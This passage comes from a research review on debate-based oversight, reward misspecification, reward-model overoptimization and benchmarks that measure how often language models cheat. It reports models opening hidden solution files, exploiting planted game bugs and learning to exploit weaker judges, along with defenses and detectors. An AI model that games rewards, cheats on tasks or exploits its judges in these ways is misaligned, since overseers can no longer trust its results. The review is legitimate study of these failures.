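After the first round, the prover earns reward by finding errors in the estimator's probabilities and correctly predicting the direction of those errors. The protocol also checks in each round whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with the one it gave before.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, of which one is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% probability of being true and still assign a 0% probability to all ten being true together. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to about 1 percentage point. The prover gains very little from a flaw that nobody can locate, whereas in the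 older protocol it would have won because its opponent had to locate the flaw.

The same rule can hurt an honest prover. If a correct proof has 100 necessary steps, a dishonest estimator could give each step a 1% chance of being wrong and claim that exactly one is. Each estimate is almost right, so the prover has little to gain by challenging it, but together they imply that the proof fails.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the overall answer changes with probability at most ρ · ε. In the 100-step proof, changing one step at random gives each step only a 1% chance of being changed but always overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

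Evidence from many independent sources is more stable. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. To remove the majority, someone would have to overturn 100 of the 400. If those 100 are chosen at random, each favorable study has a 25% chance of being overturned, and ρ is 4. Software with many overlapping tests may be similarly stable, because no single test decides whether the program works.

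A prover that knows the answers to all its subclaims and has a stable argument can guarantee itself a positive reward by being honest, whatever the estimator does. When the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol still protects against lies, but it tends to reject true claims along with false ones. This is safer than accepting both, but an honest prover can't win on those questions, however much effort it spends. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematics and keeping this kind of debate for less exact claims.

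### What the estimator has to spend

In the 2023 theorem, the amount of computation the honest debater needs doesn't depend on how strong the liar is. The prover-estimator theorem instead measures the estimator's computation in calls to the prover's strategy, so if a new prover uses ten times as much computation per call, the bound on the estimator's computation also rises tenfold. A strong enough prover could therefore beat an estimator with a fixed amount of computation, and using the same model on both sides doesn't by itself give the estimator the resources assumed in the theorem.

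The multiple can also be enormous. For q subclaims per round, d rounds and an input of length n, the size of the estimator grows at most in proportion to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

where η is the extra reward that a dishonest prover may still gain. With 2 subclaims per round, the factor 2^(3q) is 64. With 10, it is about a billion. To guarantee correct answers more than 95% of the time with ρ = 4 and five rounds, η has to be so small that 1/η² adds another factor of about 170 billion. Together, the last two factors exceed 10²⁰.

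These are upper limits from a proof, and a trained estimator might need far less. They don't grow exponentially with the length of the input if q, d and ρ stay fixed. But "comparable" effort in the theorem means something much looser than two systems running on similar hardware.

Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. In the older protocol, an opponent choosing at random among ten subclaims for five rounds would find a single hidden flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With ρ = 4, the new protocol needs on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates to give a useful training signal.

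The July 2026 version corrects the first preprint's definition of stability, which had made the main theorem wrong. The corrected theorem allows the prover to win some individual debates with false answers, as long as lying gives it no advantage on average across the whole range of questions.

### Whether training would find the honest strategy

A hardness margin counts the computation used to find a solution, including failed attempts. Both theorems bound the computation needed to run an honest strategy once it has been found, but not the training needed to find it.

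The gap is especially clear for the estimator. The proof that a good one exists uses a procedure that starts with equal probabilities for all possible answers and corrects them until no test can distinguish the estimates from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to get. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this procedure "cannot be run," so ordinary training would have to find a suitable estimator some other way.

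The theorem about training concerns equilibria, in which the prover's strategy does nearly as well as possible against an estimator that responds nearly as well as possible. At such an equilibrium, the prover gives correct answers with high probability, and developers can tell from its average reward whether training has succeeded. But the theorem doesn't show that standard training methods would reach such an equilibrium with large neural networks.

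Irving and colleagues described how training could fail if both debaters learned to be honest and then forgot how to expose lies because they no longer met any. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. They suggested training against a collection of earlier opponents, which sometimes prevents such cycles. The debaters might also cooperate against the judge if both could gain from it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single prover, which would remove the need for a well-matched opponent.

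Early evidence from training is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) describes two other experiments from 2026. In one, debate training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The other gave the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with a standard method in which an AI system supplies the feedback. Debate can thus make loopholes less attractive in some settings, but debaters may still learn to exploit the judge.

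### Debates before weaker judges

Researchers can't yet test human judges with debaters that surpass them at everything. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses hiding information from the judge or using a less capable language model as the judge instead. Results from a less capable model may be mostly noise if it can't follow the arguments. Debate may help only judges above some minimum level of ability.

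Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how debate outcomes changed with the abilities of the debaters and the judge. They had many pairs of language models play debater and judge, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts each player's chance of winning. The researchers then compared these ratings with a measure of the models' general ability.

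On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw false but popular answers, more capable models were better judges, but debaters' ratings stayed about the same as their general ability rose. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth the ratings were mostly flat for both roles. Engels and colleagues expected debaters' ratings to stay flat because debaters argue against each other, so a better liar presumably faced a better opponent. The result is encouraging for matched debaters, but it doesn't measure what happens when only the liar improves.

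A weak judge can still lose. Under the Elo formula, a judge that wins 75% of the time would win only about 49% if its judging rating fell by 200 points. Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to estimate how well a trusted model could oversee one 400 points stronger in general ability, with intermediate models as additional judges where that helped. They estimated a 51.7% chance of success for debate, about the same as a coin toss in a single debate between two answers, and a lower chance for still stronger systems.

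A larger gap between debater and judge isn't always bad, because a debater has to know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested this on code and logic problems whose answers a program could check. One model proposed an answer, another criticized it, and a weaker model judged. Debate worked better than having a single adviser argue for an answer, but only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

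Two of the pairings met neither condition, and debate had no effect in them. The rate at which their judges verified answers fell by tens of percentage points once a critic joined. In the successful cases, a single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This means that honest criticism takes less work than a full debate, but also that the experiment gives little support to the long chains of argument in the theorems.

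Carro and colleagues kept the debaters the same and varied the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, in three turns each of up to 100 words. The judges were several language models and people without expertise in the subject. By design, about half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

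| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, but the decline for Claude Sonnet 4 fell just short of significance. People's accuracy didn't improve when a single adviser argued for one answer instead. Debate helped people even though the gap in benchmark scores between them and the debaters was among the largest in the experiment. The two model judges were closer to the debaters in ability, yet one improved and the other declined, so the size of the gap doesn't predict the outcome by itself.

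People still chose the false statement in about 42% of the debates. If training had rewarded the debaters for winning, telling the truth would have earned them more reward on average than lying. But a debater that could predict which questions people would get wrong could have earned even more by lying on just those questions. Carro and colleagues didn't train the debaters, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would learn to predict those questions.

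Using several judges helped people more. Weighted voting raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of language models, even with up to seven judges. When copies of the same kind of model discussed a debate, minorities that started with the right answer switched more often than minorities that started with the wrong one. The reverse was true in more varied groups.

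## Reinforcement learners of increasing capability on flawed rewards

Researchers can study loopholes more directly by training agents of different strengths on the same flawed reward. Each agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A stronger agent might find a better policy, or one that earns more of the flawed reward while doing less of what the designer wanted.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when the second outcome is possible. They call two rewards hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise one reward and lower the other. Write P(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π, and T(π) for its average true reward. The rewards are hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

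P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π)

If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and an agent that raises its proxy reward can't lower its true reward.

### Why extra options can only remove this protection

One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house. The true reward is 1 point for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, but the proxy gives 1 point for any room. Consider three of the robot's policies:

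| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen | 1 | 3 |
| Clean the attic and the bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |

If only the first two policies are available, the rewards are unhackable, because both are higher for cleaning the kitchen than for doing nothing. Adding the third policy makes them hackable. Switching from the kitchen to the other two rooms raises the robot's proxy reward from 1 to 2 but lowers its true reward from 3 to 2.5.

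A pair of rewards is hackable if the two rewards rank two policies in opposite orders. Adding policies can make an unhackable pair hackable, but not the reverse, because the two conflicting policies are still in the larger set. If capability means having more policies to choose from, a test on a weak agent therefore doesn't show that a proxy is safe for a stronger one.

A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to a bad result, however. If the robot becomes able to clean the whole house, it can earn 3 points of proxy reward and 5.5 of true reward, more than any other policy on either measure. The proxy is still hackable, but maximizing it now also maximizes true reward. An agent's true reward can therefore fall and later recover as it gains options.

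The definition depends on which policies are available, regardless of how hard they are to find, so a loophole that takes a thousand years to find counts as much as one that takes a minute. One could connect hackability with the hardness margin by including only the policies that an optimizer can find within its budget. A proxy that is unhackable with a budget of 24 hours might then be hackable with 48.

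Acting at random also gives the robot more options. Suppose each room has a true reward of 1 and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. These rewards are unhackable as long as the robot makes definite choices. But it could clean the attic and the bedroom with a probability of 60% each, for an average of 1.2 on both rewards. Switching to this policy from cleaning the attic and the kitchen raises the proxy reward from 1 to 1.2 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.2.

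Skalse and colleagues proved that the same problem arises in general. On the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because an agent can adjust a stochastic policy by tiny amounts in any direction, and unless the two rewards rank every adjustment the same way, some adjustment raises one and lowers the other. The problem remains even among policies that are nearly optimal or involve very little randomness, because small adjustments are still possible.

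For almost any finite set of policies, however, there is an unhackable proxy that distinguishes some policies from others without ranking them exactly as the true reward does. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. The reward at that point is unhackable. In the three-policy example, a proxy could give 1 point for the kitchen and half a point for each other room. Cleaning the kitchen would then earn as much as cleaning the other two rooms, so the robot would gain nothing by switching to the worse policy, although it might still pick that policy by chance. Designers also have to know the true reward to construct a proxy this way.

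*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem about finite sets, which fails when the policies differ in only one respect. The paper also extends the idea to agents that plan with a world model, an internal model of how the world responds to their actions. A world model is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. On the set of all stochastic policies, every imperfect world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly, or all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. There is no general guarantee for finite sets.

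Planning over a shorter period can limit the damage. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and designers will accept reversed rankings of up to 1 point. If the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most 1 percentage point, the paper's formula guarantees that reversals stay within this tolerance for an effective planning horizon of up to 11 steps. A model that is 100 times more accurate extends the limit only to 101 steps. An agent that becomes better at long-term planning therefore needs a far more accurate model to stay within the same tolerance.

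Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. If an agent learning to wash dishes could also solve climate change, its rewards might be hackable, but it would be very unlikely to discover that policy during training. Experiments are needed to determine how often training finds a harmful policy.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments on this question. They used four simulated environments:

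- In the traffic simulation, the agent controls the acceleration of self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where an on-ramp joins a highway or where a highway narrows from four lanes to one.
- In the pandemic simulation, the agent decides every day whether to tighten, loosen or keep the social-distancing rules for a population modeled on Austin, Texas. It sees test results but not the true number of infections.
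- In the diabetes simulation, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane over a river.

The agents learned from nine flawed proxy rewards in total. Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of each agent's neural network, increasing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. They measured how proxy reward and true reward changed with size.

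| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
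| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine settings, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The kind of flaw seems to have mattered. True reward fell in one of the four settings where the proxy measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and in four of the five where it measured something different or measured only part of the road. Nine settings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that leaving out a goal is more dangerous than slightly undervaluing it.

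### The car that never merges

Pan and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for a sudden change in behavior as capability rises. Their clearest example is the traffic simulation, where the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge from the on-ramp, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

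Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 20 meters per second. If it stops, the other 20 continue at 25 meters per second, and the average over all 21 cars rises to almost 24. Stopping therefore earns a higher reward, but the stopped car never arrives, so the average commute becomes much longer.

Stopping a car is a very simple policy that a small network could presumably represent, so network size must have affected what training found, rather than just what the network could do. Pan and colleagues didn't measure how much search either policy required, so the change in behavior doesn't show when stopping became as easy to find as merging. An agent that adopts the highest-scoring policy it can find will stop its car as soon as training reaches that policy, even if merging is still much easier to find.

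A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning that true reward would drop with larger ones. The agents with smaller networks merged properly, and their true reward showed no sign of the drop.

The phase transition in the pandemic simulation was less obviously a loophole. The proxy rewarded low infection and loose restrictions but left out political cost. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier than smaller ones, before hospitals showed signs of an outbreak, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward penalized strict rules when few people were visibly ill, on the assumption that the public would resent them.

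The diabetes result also depends on the choice of true goal. The proxy rewarded a low risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and larger networks reduced that risk but gave more insulin. The true reward was based on the cost to a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment, at $1,350 for each emergency visit and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, so at those prices it must have used more than about 4,200 extra units of insulin for each visit it prevented. A patient who cared only about health would have preferred the larger networks' treatment.

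### Settings where capability did no harm

In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the ordinary game score, which players earn partly by destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less, but their better flying took them past so many checkpoints that their game scores rose along with the reward they were trained on.

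Even so, some agents in this game exploited a bug that let them stop the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, so they survived without shooting or going anywhere. The overall trend with network size can be harmless even when individual agents exploit loopholes.

Harm can also depend on which kind of capability increases. Pan and colleagues tested three others, each in a single environment:

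1. They trained agents for longer on the Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. True reward rose at first and then fell, although larger networks had done no harm with the same kind of flaw.
2. They let traffic agents control acceleration more precisely. Proxy reward stayed about the same, but true reward fell.
3. They gave pandemic agents better information by testing more of the population. Proxy reward again stayed about the same, while true reward tended to fall slightly.

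In the second and third tests, the agents lost true reward without gaining much proxy reward, so a designer who watched only the proxy would have seen almost no change.

A proxy can also correlate strongly with the true reward and still be unsafe to optimize. In most of Pan and colleagues' settings, the two were clearly correlated both early in training and at the end, though less so at the end. Only the proxy that replaced commute time with speed correlated negatively. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reused the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulations and found that each proxy correlated with the true reward under a sensible starting policy, but training on it led to reward hacking.

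Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They tested three detectors on five tasks. A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 45.2% to 88.9%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. One possible reason, given in *Correlated Proxies*, is that two agents can choose similar actions moment by moment but end up in very different situations. The paper found that comparing the situations agents reach identified reward hacking better than comparing their actions.

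Another approach is to change the reward itself. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains agents against a set of plausible proxies, each sufficiently correlated with the true reward. An agent then has less to gain from a flaw that only one proxy has. Pan and colleagues had suggested a similar approach as future work.

Recent theory also supports the idea that an intermediate level of capability can be best. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behavior is safe. Under these conditions, limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Designers would have to know the right limit, and the traffic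 agents show how abruptly an agent can pass it.

### Larger language models against a reward model

The networks in these simulations were tiny compared with language models, which usually learn from a different kind of reward. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested whether a larger language model exploits the reward model's mistakes sooner.

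Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized a language model to score highly on one of the smaller models, the proxy, and used the large model's score as the true reward. As optimization continued, the true reward rose at first and then fell, which they call overoptimization.

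They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which indicates how far a model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. For example, if a trained model gives only answers that used to make up a random thousandth of its output, its KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. With best-of-N selection, true reward followed the formula

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

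where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly errors cancel it. True reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. A similar formula worked for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which means that designers could delay the peak by improving the check.

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters to test the effect of size. The larger model gave better answers before optimization and had less to gain from it. But true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and true reward was also almost the same. With reinforcement learning, the larger model stayed closer to its starting point over the same number of training steps.

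This was the opposite of what Gao and colleagues had expected, and it differs from the traffic result. One possible reason is that Pan and colleagues' agents had to discover a policy from scratch, while both language models started by imitating good human answers. Gao and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have imitated people more accurately without optimizing the reward any harder. They also compared only two sizes and warned that they might have missed a trend.

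Later work treated the finding as more settled than that. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for instance, cited it to justify the choice of language model for its own experiments. But *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared four sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, and got a mixed result. The reward models in these experiments were themselves language models that judged the answers. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger models earned more true reward throughout. When it reasoned first, the larger models peaked sooner:

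| Size of the trained model | Training step at which true reward peaked |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion | Near the end of the recorded training |
| 4 billion | About 320 |
| 8 billion | About 130 |

The 8-billion-parameter model also had the highest peak. Developers who stopped at the right time would get the best results from it, but those who used a schedule that suited the 4-billion-parameter model would train it more than twice as long as they should. The results don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared models at equal KL divergence instead of equal training steps. The largest model may have peaked early because it moved away from its starting point faster, but the paper doesn't identify a cause.

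Designers can also make a reward model harder to exploit by collecting more human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this helps. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√(min{log M, K})

Optimizing beyond K = log M brings no additional gain and may do harm. The formula closely matched experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward.

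With best-of-N selection, K grows with the logarithm of N, so choosing among 1,000 times as many answers requires at least about 1,000 times as many comparisons for the extra search to remain useful. A designer who relies on human comparisons therefore has to do much more work to stay ahead than one who lengthens an encryption key.

All these formulas describe models that raise their scores without deliberately manipulating the reward. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do that, and warned that the trends might no longer hold once models could. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that larger models trained on proxy rewards have begun to reason explicitly about the proxy. It also reports that when some exploits are blocked, models turn to the remaining ones, much as the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy would predict.

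### When extreme errors defeat stronger selection

Whether more optimization eventually does harm also depends on how often a reward model makes very large mistakes. If its errors are heavy-tailed, the answers chosen by best-of-N selection can end up no better than random picks as N grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves similar results for other ways of optimizing a reward.

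A high score can come from a good answer or from a large error, and the tails of the quality and error distributions determine which is more likely. The error has a heavy tail if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. For example, the error has a heavy tail if that chance is 1/x³, while true quality has a light tail if it follows a standard bell curve.

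| Level | Chance that quality exceeds it | Chance that the error exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.6% |
| 10 | About 1 in 10²³ | 0.1% |

A large error is about 5 times as likely as high quality at a level of 2, about 500 times as likely at 4, and far more likely still at 10. An optimizer that selects for higher scores therefore selects almost entirely for errors. If the error is instead independent of quality and has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the average true reward without limit.

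Developers often try to prevent reward hacking by penalizing the model during training for moving away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail when errors in the proxy reward have heavy tails. In the same example, if one answer in 1,000 has an error of at least 10,000 and the trained model otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward rises by at least about 10. Its true reward hardly changes, and its KL divergence is only about 0.02. If the errors followed a standard bell curve, such answers would have been so rare at the start that the same change would require a KL divergence of about 50,000.

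Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and the scores mostly looked like a bell curve. They also used an algorithm to search for high-scoring texts. A model that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. This suggests that the errors have light tails, though the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

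If light tails were enough to prevent overoptimization, the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments should not have led to it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors aren't independent of quality. Answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes may also be worse in other ways. Another possibility is that Gao and colleagues' reward models had heavier tails.

Another of their examples shows how much independence matters. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of the average. Both distributions have light tails, and the errors average zero at every level of quality. But only about one answer in a billion is good enough to deserve a score above 6, while more than one in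 10,000 is a mediocre answer that scores above 6 because of an error. As the required score rises, almost all the selected answers come from this middle group. Their average quality therefore levels off instead of growing without limit. It settles near one standard deviation above the mean, because the best answers in the group need the smallest errors to pass. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, which doesn't account for this selection within the group.

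El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the error distribution determines whether too much optimization is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds that optimization also fails in some cases with light-tailed errors. In those cases, a lighter tail makes true value fall faster as the required score rises.

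Designers can remove a heavy tail by capping the reward, but the cap can introduce a new flaw. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where huge gains and losses are a real part of the goal. If designers capped its reward in both directions, the agent would have no reason to avoid turning a large loss into a ruinous one.

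## Experiments that vary the difficulty of cheating or of honest work

A more capable agent usually finds both honest work and cheating easier, so a change in how often it cheats doesn't show which of the two became easier faster. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the model the same and making only honest work or only cheating harder.

### A hidden answer in a word game

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave language models text-based games to play and access to a simulated file system. One game was Wordle, in which the player has six guesses to find a secret five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. A file in the system contained the word, and software recorded every time a model opened it. Opening files didn't use up guesses. The researchers hid the file at six levels of difficulty:

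| Level | Location of the solution file |
|---|---|
| 0 | In the model's home folder, with the location given in the instructions |
| 1 | In the home folder, among other files |
| 2 | One folder down |
| 3 | Two folders down, with decoys at every level |
| 4 | In a larger set of folders with more decoys |
| 5 | As at level 4, but encrypted, with the key in a separate folder |

Five models each had 30 runs per level, 900 in total. The hack rate, the share of runs in which a model opened the file, fell as the level rose. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file in every run at level 0 and never at any other level. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened it at higher levels, but less often. In one recorded run, Gemini wrote that it had used a file it decrypted in the previous game, so encryption did not always stop it.

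The three models that kept cheating were also slightly better players. Across 11 games with a hidden solution, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 Codex won 73%, 72% and 65% of the games they played without cheating, compared with 63% for Qwen and 57% for Kimi. This fits the idea that a stronger searcher can reach loopholes that a weaker one can't, but the gap between GPT-5 Codex and Qwen is too small to rank them confidently.

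Lack of skill also doesn't explain why Qwen and Kimi stopped cheating at level 1, where they only had to list the files in their own folder. Qwen opened hidden solutions in 12% of its runs across the 11 games, and Kimi in 1.8%, so both could find such files. Only the level 0 instructions mentioned the file's location, and the models may have taken this as permission to open it. Thirty runs without cheating are also compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 10%.

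A loophole can take much longer to find than to use again. In 20 runs per model, Roth and colleagues had Claude, GPT-5 Codex and Gemini play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before they first cheated, but then almost always cheated again.

### Longer honest work

Roth and colleagues also made the games themselves harder. They cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle with up to 50 random moves instead of 5. Each of the five models played each game 10 times at each of five difficulty levels. The models could cheat by opening a solution file or exploiting a bug planted in the game's code. Hack rates rose with difficulty for most models and games.

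In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and must never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The bug removed that last rule. With n disks, an honest solution takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, while a solution that uses the bug takes only 2n − 1.

| Disks | Honest moves | Moves with the bug | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 31 | 9 | 0.29 |
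| 7 | 127 | 13 | 0.10 |

These margins don't include the effort of finding the bug, but they show how much more a model gains from cheating as the puzzle grows. In Wordle with two guesses, cheating is the only reliable way to win, not just the easier one, because an honest player will usually lose however hard it thinks.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* brings the same comparison to more realistic work. Its tasks include cleaning data, investigating computer logs and speeding up programs, and each comes in a standard and a hard version. The hard versions have 2 to 10 times as much data, tighter time and memory limits and more hidden checks, but are meant to leave the loopholes unchanged. A successful honest run took a median of 12 tool calls, such as running a command or a piece of code, on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones. All 13 models cheated more on the hard tasks. Seven of them show the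 range:

| Model | Hack rate on standard tasks | Hack rate on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The average of the 13 rates doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. Models with nonzero cheating rates below 1% on the standard tasks cheated about 4.5 to 6.5 times as often on the hard ones, while models with higher rates cheated about 1.6 to 2.1 times as often. A designer who tested only the standard tasks would therefore have underestimated cheating most for the models that looked safest.

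The rises from zero were not statistically significant by themselves, but the evidence is stronger for all the models together. If each model were equally likely to cheat more or less on hard tasks, all 13 would cheat more only about one time in 8,000. This calculation treats the models as independent, but they worked on the same tasks and several came from the same companies.

The loopholes may not have stayed exactly the same either. The hard tasks contained more decoys, and the benchmark's file-access rules treat decoys as information that agents should not be able to use. Tighter limits could also have made some honest solutions impossible instead of just longer. The medians of 12 and 23 tool calls cover only successful honest runs, so they don't include the effort spent on failures.

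Honest work can also become harder because an agent can't tell whether it has succeeded. When agents had to complete several steps in sequence, hack rates rose sharply once the sequence reached five steps. The fifth step was the first one graded on hidden data, so the agents could no longer check their own work. However, each model attempted only five sequences of each length, so the average hack rate of 8.1% at length five corresponds to about 5 cheating runs out of 65.

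The benchmark also tests four defenses that make loopholes harder to exploit but leave honest work about as hard: random changes to intermediate files, checks on each step, better protection of the scoring system and less access to files. Each defense alone lowered the average hack rate from 6.5% to between 3.8% and 5.2%. All four together lowered it to 0.8%, compared with the roughly 1.3% expected if their effects were independent. Models still completed almost as many tasks as before (82.8%, down from 83.2%).

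Unlike the constraints in Lumpyproletariat's objection to titotal, these defenses did not share a weakness that the models exploited. But the test covered only loopholes that current models can find. Kunvar Thaman, who built the benchmark, expects such defenses to become less effective as models learn to find subtler loopholes, unless designers keep improving the checks.

### Learning a harder loophole

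All these models had finished training before the experiments began. During training, the effort needed to cheat affects how soon a model learns a loophole, and possibly whether it ever does.

Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on about 24,000 math problems. The prompt leaked the correct answer either directly or as a calculation with one, two or three steps, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. With the direct leak, the model came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each additional calculation step delayed this, but all four versions ended up with nearly the same reward.

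The extra difficulty therefore delayed the hack without preventing it. But even three steps of simple arithmetic are much easier than most of the problems, so the margin was probably below 1 in every version. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the loophole were harder than the honest work.

Harder loopholes were also easier to detect. When the model had to calculate the leaked answer, it wrote the calculation in its reasoning, and a larger language model that checked the reasoning could spot the cheating. The checker often missed cheating that used a directly leaked answer, which the model could do without writing anything suspicious.

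A loophole is also harder to learn if the model rarely produces it by chance. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a company blog post without peer review, describes experiments on this with a 1-billion-parameter model. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the training algorithm secretly rewarded a particular word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word at the start | Training steps until half the stories had it |
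|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

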